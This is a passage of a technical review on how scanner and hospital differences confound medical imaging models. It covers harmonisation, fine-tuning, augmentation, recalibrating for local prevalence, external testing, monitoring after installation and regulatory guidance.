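ComBat lowered the score in 34 of the 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. Nine of the 14 improvements were on CAMELYON16, the largest being 7.8 points. On the breast cancer types, ComBat lowered the score in 11 of 12 combinations, by up to 8.5 points for KEEP. The two models that had separated these types best had the most performance to lose.

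The hippocampus example suggests that as the link between centre and cancer approaches 1, the difference between the centres' average embeddings increasingly consists of the difference between the cancers. A method that estimates a shift for each centre then cannot separate the centre effect from the difference between the cancers. ComBat also corrects each number in the embedding separately, so it does not remove differences between centres in how the numbers vary together.

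The experiment was limited to tasks with two classes and two centres, and its training sets were small because every strength of link had to use the same number of slides. The average loss of 0.63 points is also small compared with the differences between the foundation models, so a developer would gain more from choosing CONCH over Kaiko than from any decision about ComBat.

### Fine-tuning on the same tissue

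ComBat has to infer a scanner's effect from different patients, but a developer can observe it directly when the same tissue has gone through several scanners. SPECTRA, the fine-tuning method whose PathoROB scores appeared earlier, uses the PLISM slides for this. Each training step takes 900 tissue spots, each under two combinations of stain and scanner. It adjusts the network to move the two embeddings of each spot closer together and the embeddings of different spots apart. All the candidates for a match share the same stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner does not help the network find the right one. The number of parameters trained is less than 5% of the number in the original model.

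The researchers excluded two scanners and three stains from training. On image pairs that involved them, the tuned models picked the matching spot out of 256 candidates at least 99% of the time across scanners and 88% to 93% of the time across stains. Tuning also raised the Robustness Index and improved classification of whole slides from another archive, CPTAC, for all seven models. However, the probabilities of several models became less well calibrated on other tasks.

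Filiot and colleagues raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 with their fine-tuning method. After fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node patches from five Dutch hospitals grouped by the presence of cancer, with an agreement of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01. None of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning. Average scores on slide-level tasks such as grading and survival prediction rose for all ten models, so the loss possible under the worst-scanner result did not appear on these benchmarks. This may be because the scanners in use are all good enough to show most of what these tasks require.

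Neither evaluation repeats Carretero and colleagues' test of training a classifier on data in which centre and class are correlated. Fine-tuning makes the centre less prominent in the embedding, which should weaken the shortcut, but a classifier could still use the remaining centre information if the correlation is strong enough. Filiot and colleagues have released only two of the tuned models and no description of the tuning procedure, whereas the training code for SPECTRA is public.

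### Changing the images during training

A developer who knows what the misleading trace looks like can add it to training images at random, so that it no longer predicts the label. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model that marks where it is safe to cut in video of keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder. The 2,627 training and test images came from 136 institutions. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments and the light in the safe zone, so a model can learn to mark whatever is near an instrument. An external test would not reveal this, because surgeons everywhere work in the same way.

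The researchers measured the problem with pairs of video frames in which the instrument had moved but the background had not. A model that ignored the instrument would mark the same zones in both. The overlap between the two predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.87 over 23 short clips. After training with two instrument images pasted at random positions into every picture, the average rose to 0.91, and the overlap in the worst clip rose from 0.67 to 0.77. Pasting black shapes of the same outline instead gave an average of 0.88, so covering part of the picture did not explain the gain. Refitting only the last layer of the network on less biased data, a common remedy, left the average at 0.87.

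To make the model less sensitive to the light, they brightened random areas of the images during training. After this training, a simulated light shining into the safe zone made the model relabel 1.5% of dangerous pixels as safe, down from 5%.

Some clips did not improve, and Protserov and colleagues could not find out why. Predictions can also agree from frame to frame and still be wrong. Accuracy on the test images stayed about the same, which the researchers expected because those images contain the same bias. To show a benefit for patients, they would need to test recordings of less experienced surgeons, which they have not yet done.

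Data augmentation helps a model work on other scanners only to the extent that the developer can imitate how those scanners affect images. Varying the colours of a slide or the compression of a photograph is easy, but imitating one machine's noise is much harder, and the developer must first know that the noise matters.

### What data each method needs

| Method | Data it needs | Where it breaks down |
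|---|---|---|
| ComBat | The site of every patient, including new ones, and enough people of similar age and sex at each site | Site and diagnosis coincide |
| ComBat fitted to healthy people | Confirmed healthy people on every scanner | Undetected disease among the controls |
| Adversary or dependence penalty | The site of every training image, and both diagnoses at each site | Prevalence differs and the method demands full independence |
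| The same, within each diagnosis | Also labels that mean the same at every site | The disease looks different between sites, or one scanner is much worse |
| Fine-tuning on matched images | The same tissue on several scanners, without diagnoses | Differences that the matched images do not contain |
| Random changes to images | A known trace that the developer can imitate, without site labels | Traces that nobody has noticed |

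ComBat cannot correct scans from a new hospital until there are enough of them to estimate the hospital's shift and scale. The other methods produce models that do not need the site as an input at prediction time.

Matched images can help even when each site in the dataset has only one diagnosis, because they are collected separately and show the scanner's effect without reference to the disease. They are harder to obtain for X-rays and CT than for tissue slides. A developer could scan test objects, or a few volunteers where the radiation dose allows it, but test objects have no disease, so their images would not show whether a scanner hides small tumours.

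## Deciding whether a model is fit for a particular hospital

Whether a developer needs to remove the scanner's marks depends on where the model will be used. A model that recognises the scanner gives better probabilities at hospitals A and B than one that ignores it, and goes wrong only at hospital C.

### Links that will still hold in use

As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the setting where the model will be used, without the faults of the training data, and asking whether a link the model might rely on would still exist. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would, so if a model for brain scans cannot estimate age well from the image, the developer may need to supply age as a separate input. Links created by a past labelling policy would disappear when the policy changed. For example, if doctors used to underdiagnose one group of patients and have since stopped,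 a model that learned the old pattern will go on underdiagnosing them.

Jones and Glocker prove that removing information about a patient's group can help only if the link between group and disease will weaken or disappear in the model's future patients. Ordinary training makes a network encode the group only if it improves the prediction beyond what the disease features offer. If future patients resemble the training patients in every respect, the group will still improve the prediction, so removing it must reduce accuracy. The proof assumes unlimited data, but it agrees with several earlier comparisons, which tested removal methods on held-out data from the same source and found no consistent gain.

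| Link in the training data | At the new hospital | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Age and Alzheimer's disease | Holds | Keep it, and supply age if the image does not show it |
| Hospital and prevalence | Holds with a different value | Keep it out of the model and correct for local prevalence |
| Portable machine and pneumonia | Usually holds | Accept it in a model that acts alone, but not in one that advises a doctor who knows about the machine |
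| Past labelling policy and diagnosis | Gone | Relabel the images |

A developer who relabels the training cases has to relabel the test cases too, because the new model will look worse on any that still have the old labels.

### Giving the model the site as an input

If knowing the hospital helps prediction, the developer can supply it as a separate input alongside the image, instead of leaving the network to infer it from noise and markers. The model can then use the right base rate of disease for each hospital in its training data and compare a reading with what is normal for that hospital's scanner. Anyone can also change the hospital input and see how much the prediction changes, which is much harder when the information is spread through the pixels.

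The reasons against including the hospital column are stronger for a model that will be used at other hospitals. A new hospital has no entry in the column, and the network can still read the scanner marks. The column and the marks always agree at A and B, so the training data cannot determine how much of the 21-fold difference in prior odds the model attributes to each. Suppose the split is equal, a factor of about 4.6 each. Hospital C has A's scanner and B's prevalence, so its staff might enter "B" as the nearest match. The model would then give a patient with the shadow a probability of 27% instead of the correct 7.5%, because the marks still shift the prediction towards A.

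Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, gave every network the scanner's serial number as an input. They predicted scores on cognitive tests, not a diagnosis, from brain scans of up to 9,686 children at 21 American sites. Published advice on this dataset is to use the serial number as a covariate when comparing groups. In all 27 of the study's summaries, the scanner was the most influential non-imaging input, ahead of age, family income and parents' education.

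That ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scanner's score adds up one column per machine, so it can grow with the number of machines, and because the scanner is also a proxy for where the children live. Without regional brain measurements, the non-imaging inputs still explained about 25% of the variation in total cognition scores, compared with 37% for the best combination with brain data. Rahman and colleagues did not test their networks on a scanner absent from the training data, so their results do not show whether the serial number helps or harms a model that moves to another hospital.

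Other developers have left the hospital out of their models. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, predicted whether an infection would resist an antibiotic, using 7.5 million test results from four American medical centres. Adding a column for the hospital changed the median AUC by less than 0.001, and the released models omit it. The comparison is little evidence of whether the column would improve the predicted probabilities, though, because they calculated AUCs within each hospital, where the column has the same value for everybody and can hardly change the ranking.

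### Correcting the odds for a new hospital

A model that ignores the site still needs the local prevalence. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues let users of their web application enter it, and the program then adjusts the prediction by Bayes' rule. It divides out the prior odds of the training data and multiplies by those of the hospital:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{local}}=\text{odds}_{\text{model}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{local}}/(1-\pi_{\text{local}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

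The model that reads only the shadow gives everyone who has it a probability of 43% (odds 0.762). The pooled training data from A and B have a prevalence of 16% (odds 0.190), and C has 2% (odds 0.0204). The corrected odds are 0.762 × 0.0204 / 0.190 = 0.082, a probability of 7.5%, which is exactly right. The correction needs no images from C and no retraining, and it leaves the AUC unchanged.

To test the correction, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models on three of the hospitals and applied them to the fourth. They measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Across 20 combinations of model and hospital, the correction narrowed this gap in 15 and reduced the average from 0.044 to 0.033. Where the local prevalence differed from the training data by at least three percentage points, the average fell from 0.061 to 0.037. These results are somewhat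 optimistic, because the researchers used the true prevalence among the test patients, which a real hospital would have to estimate from past records.

The formula holds only if prevalence is the only difference between the new hospital and the training data. Each finding must be equally common among diseased patients in both, and likewise among healthy ones. The correction would also introduce an error where radiologists label by the image alone. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) presents a workflow based on the same idea, in which the hospital estimates its prevalence, recalibrates the model, and chooses performance measures suited to that prevalence. The researchers still consider a test on the hospital's own data indispensable.

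### When recalibration cannot repair a model

The model that recognises the scanner gives patients with the shadow at C a probability of 63%. The formula lowers this to 15.5%, which is still twice the true figure, because it divides by the pooled prevalence of 16%. For an image with A's marks, the model started from 30%, which nobody at C would know.

A hospital can fix this particular error with its own outcome data. It runs the model on recent patients whose diagnoses it knows, then multiplies all the predicted odds by whatever factor makes the predicted number of cases match the actual number. At C that factor is 1/21, and it makes every probability correct. The estimated factor is rough if the disease is rare. With 20 cases among 1,000 patients, the corrected odds could be about 1.6 times too high or too low (95% interval).

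A hospital that owns both makes of scanner cannot correct the model with a single factor, because the error differs between the makes. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor leaves the AUC at 0.65. A separate factor for each make would restore it to 0.80, provided enough diseased patients have been scanned on each.

Recalibration cannot help a model that detects only the source of an image. At a hospital with one scanner, the model gives every patient the same probability, and recalibration moves that probability to the local prevalence. The model is then perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish patients with the disease from those without it, so calibration and AUC have to be judged together.

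A model can also assume the wrong prevalence and have the wrong spread of predictions at the same time. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) trained models on the first phase of a long-running Alzheimer's study and tested them on people who joined later. The proportion who developed the disease differed by 32.8 percentage points between the two groups. The AUC was still 0.873, but the calibration slope was 2.06, which means the predicted risks were much too close together. Adjusting the prior odds cannot correct the slope.

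The researchers therefore refitted the slope and the starting odds on half of the new patients. On the other half, the slope was 0.68, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.00. They considered this compatible with perfect calibration, but it's at least as compatible with overcorrection. A more flexible method, which can fit any rising curve, did much worse on the same 205 patients, with a slope of 0.14. A hospital with a few hundred local cases should adjust only one or two numbers.

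### Planning an external test

The developer should finalize everything before the test, including the weights, image preparation and decision threshold. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of prostate cancer detection on MRI, is a good template. The researchers developed their models on data from one London hospital group and will test them, unchanged, on five outside cohorts. Three consist of patients referred for diagnosis and two come from population screening, where cancer is normally much rarer, so the test will challenge the models' predicted probabilities as well as their ranking of patients. For each cohort, the researchers plan to report the AUC, sensitivity and specificity at thresholds chosen in advance, predictive values, and the calibration plot, slope and intercept.

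A developer with data from several hospitals but no outside partner can test by leaving out one hospital at a time. With four hospitals, this means training four models, each on three hospitals, and testing each on the remaining one. The developer should report all four results, since an average can hide a failure at one hospital. The procedure evaluates the training method, not the final model, which is trained on all four hospitals and has not itself been tested. If the developer has already tried out design choices on a hospital's data, that hospital no longer counts as new.

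As with a matched test set, a small number of diseased patients makes the result imprecise. The margins below are approximate 95% intervals.

| Diseased patients | Patients needed at 2% prevalence | Margin around an AUC of 0.80 | Margin around the ratio of actual to predicted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | ±0.12 | ±44% |
| 100 | 5,000 | ±0.05 | ±20% |
| 200 | 10,000 | ±0.04 | ±14% |

Some sites, such as specialist clinics, can have few healthy patients rather than few diseased ones. For each site, the developer should report the share of diseased patients the model finds and the share of healthy patients it flags. Pooling the results across sites brings back the confounding by hospital that the external test was meant to avoid.

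Most studies do not report an independent external test or calibration results. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and could confirm an independent external test in 24.5% of them. Only ten (1.4%) reported anything on calibration or uncertainty. Calibration is reported more often in neurosurgery, where *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) found results in 36.2% of studies.

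The neurosurgery review also found a pooled AUC of 0.86 both across all studies and across those with an external or later test. These two figures average over different sets of models, so their agreement doesn't show that models keep their accuracy at a new hospital. Studies that test the same model where it was developed and at an outside centre are more informative. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), 27 of the 78 reviewed studies had done so, and accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points at the outside centre.

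### How models fared on other scanners

The effect of a device is clearest when a test changes one thing at a time. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect COVID-19 on 300 X-rays from one Fujifilm model at a Spanish hospital. They tested it on 94 new images from that hospital and three sets of 94 from a second one. Half of the patients in every set had COVID-19, so knowing the device would not help predict the diagnosis.

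| Test images from the second hospital | What differs from training | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Same Fujifilm model | Hospital | 0.10 |
| Carestream | Hospital and image processing | 0.19 |
| General Electric | Also how pixel values relate to X-ray exposure | 0.34 |

The network did no better than chance on the General Electric images. The General Electric device records exposure on a linear scale, while the other two use a logarithmic one. The researchers only resized the images and rescaled the pixel values, which left this difference in place. Because the study had only one device of each kind, it can't prove that the scale caused the failure. For a hospital choosing a model, approval at another hospital means little if that hospital owned the same machine.

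*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* is the more realistic case, because disease and scanner were linked. The researchers used 460 liver MRI scans from three machines to predict the stage of scarring, with cirrhosis as the last stage. They trained the model on scans from two machines and tested it on scans from the third. Their main measure was a C index, the share of patient pairs from the same scanner that the model puts in the right order of severity. As with the AUC, guessing gives 0.5.

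| Held-out scanner | Scans | Cirrhosis | C index of the neural network | Accuracy for cirrhosis, 50% cut-off | Accuracy, cut-off tuned on that scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips, 3 tesla | 157 | 38% | 0.58 | 62% | 64% |
| Siemens, 3 tesla | 230 | 61% | 0.68 | 39% | 74% |
| Siemens, 1.5 tesla | 73 | 52% | 0.68 | 48% | 71% |

At the usual cut-off, the network was only as accurate as calling every scan free of cirrhosis, although it ranked patients better than chance on all three machines. A cut-off chosen only to match the training prevalence needs no local diagnoses. It helped on the Siemens machines but lowered accuracy on the Philips machine to 54%.

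The choice of test also changed which model looked best. When all three scanners appeared in training, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) using 198 numerical measurements did not differ significantly from the network, with a C index of 0.72 against 0.75. When the test scanner was left out of training, the random forest scored 0.56 and the network 0.65, a significant difference. The average of the two models had a higher mean AUC than the network alone, 0.651 against 0.627, but the network was ahead when one comparison with only five patients in the milder group was excluded.

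Holding out a scanner also exposed a bug. In 115 scans, the program that cut out the liver had missed it, and most of the random forest's measurements defaulted to zero. Of the affected patients, 74 of the 93 scanned on two of the machines had cirrhosis, but none of the 22 scanned on the 1.5-tesla machine did. A forest trained on the first two machines could therefore learn that zeros meant cirrhosis. Its AUC on the 1.5-tesla machine was 0.17, whereas the AUC in pooled cross-validation was 0.73. After the researchers fixed the bug, the AUC was 0.52 on the held-out machine and 0.57 in pooled cross-validation, so the bug had inflated the pooled score. The result for the 1.5-tesla machine is the least independent of the three, because the researchers had used that machine to check earlier versions of their models.

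Stable results across hospitals need the same scepticism. *A cross-modal generative model for incomplete and degraded prostate MRI* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.831, 0.819 and 0.814 at three outside hospitals in China. The smallest contributed 50 patients. If half of them had cancer, the margin of error for its AUC is about ±0.12, so a real difference of 0.1 between hospitals could easily have gone unnoticed.

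A model's performance can also fall for reasons unrelated to the scanner. A COVID-19 network from the University of Chicago had an AUC of 0.76 on its test set and 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same hospital. Age, sex, equipment and date did not explain the gap. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, then retrained the network on 200 random resamplings of the original training data. On the original test set, the AUC averaged 0.71 and never exceeded 0.73, so the published 0.76 may be partly due to a lucky split. Resampling also leaves out roughly a third of the distinct patients each time, which could lower the scores by itself. Still, a developer should repeat the split several times before attributing a fall to the scanner.

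### What an external test misses

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a good result on external data is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease. A model can also do well by using links between disease and imaging practice that most hospitals share. In the earlier example, 60% of pneumonia patients and 15% of other patients are imaged on a portable X-ray machine. If every hospital follows this practice, a model that uses only the machine's marks has an AUC of 0.725 at all of them. A model that uses only the usual pneumonia shadow, which is equally informative on either machine, scores 0.80, and one that uses both scores 0.87 in every internal and external test.

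The second model's whole advantage comes from detecting that the patient could not leave the bed, which the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knew. Both models score 0.80 among patients examined with the portable machine, but a hospital comparing their overall scores would buy the second. A doctor who takes the second model's output as a reading of the lungs will also count the patient's condition twice, once from their own knowledge and once through the model.

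The developer should calculate the AUC within groups the doctor can already identify, such as ward patients or portable images. The developer should also build a baseline from the facts available before the image (age, ward, view and reason for the examination) and report how much the model adds to it. Including more hospitals will not help, because the same confounding occurs in each one.

### After installation

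An external test measures how a model performs on the scanners that hospitals had when they supplied the data. Suppose hospital C has recalibrated the model that recognises A's scanner, and its probabilities are now correct. C then replaces its scanner with one of B's make. The model divides every patient's odds by 21, in addition to applying the correction. The predicted risk for a patient with the shadow falls from 7.5% to 0.4%, and the model predicts one case per 1,000 patients instead of 20, although it has not been changed. A new reconstruction setting or a software update on the scanner could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

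This failure is easy to catch because the average predicted risk falls sharply before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. Over the first 200 patients, the predicted probabilities would add up to about 0.2 cases instead of the usual four. A hospital should therefore record the scanner's serial number, software version and protocol with each prediction, and plot the average predicted risk for each machine every week.

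A change in disease prevalence hardly shows up on such a plot. If prevalence at C doubles to 4%, the share of patients with the shadow rises only from 21.2% to 22.4%. The model predicts 21 cases per 1,000 patients, while the true number is 40. Only confirmed diagnoses, which arrive late, will reveal the error.

| What to monitor | Needs diagnoses? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, software version and protocol | No | A change that calls for a new local test |
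| Average predicted risk for each machine | No | New equipment or settings, or a different kind of patient |
| Predicted against actual cases | Yes | A change in prevalence or in how doctors diagnose |
| AUC for each machine | Yes, and many | Loss of the ability to tell sick from healthy |

Recorded diagnoses can also become misleading once doctors act on the model. If they order further tests only for the patients it flags, the cases it misses never enter the record, and its apparent sensitivity rises. Testing a small random sample of unflagged patients makes it possible to estimate how many cases the model misses. If a sepsis warning leads to early antibiotics, the treatment may prevent the predicted outcome, and the warning then counts as a false alarm.

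### What guidelines and regulators ask

Reporting checklists already cover much of this. Under TRIPOD+AI, the checklist for prediction models, researchers should describe where their data come from, report calibration as well as discrimination, and explain how they handled differences between clusters such as hospitals. CLAIM, the checklist for medical imaging, also covers how the images were acquired. Studies often follow these checklists only in part. In the review of fetal ultrasound, the median study followed 64% of TRIPOD+AI and 71% of CLAIM. Twelve of the 78 studies concerned a device with regulatory clearance, and only one of these twelve published complete documentation of both the model and the dataset.

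The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its expectations for the whole life of a device in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft asks manufacturers to describe how and where they collected their data and to report performance in relevant subgroups. It is non-binding and marked as not for implementation. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, which holds topics it takes up as resources permit. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that guidance on AI was among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

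FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to a model when it first applies for clearance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, though changes outside the plan may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Such a plan could include retraining the model on images from a new make of scanner.

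For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training and test data to reflect the geographical, contextual and functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. For hospital C, this means data from clinics with the same machines and mix of patients as C. As of late 2026, these requirements do not yet apply to medical devices.
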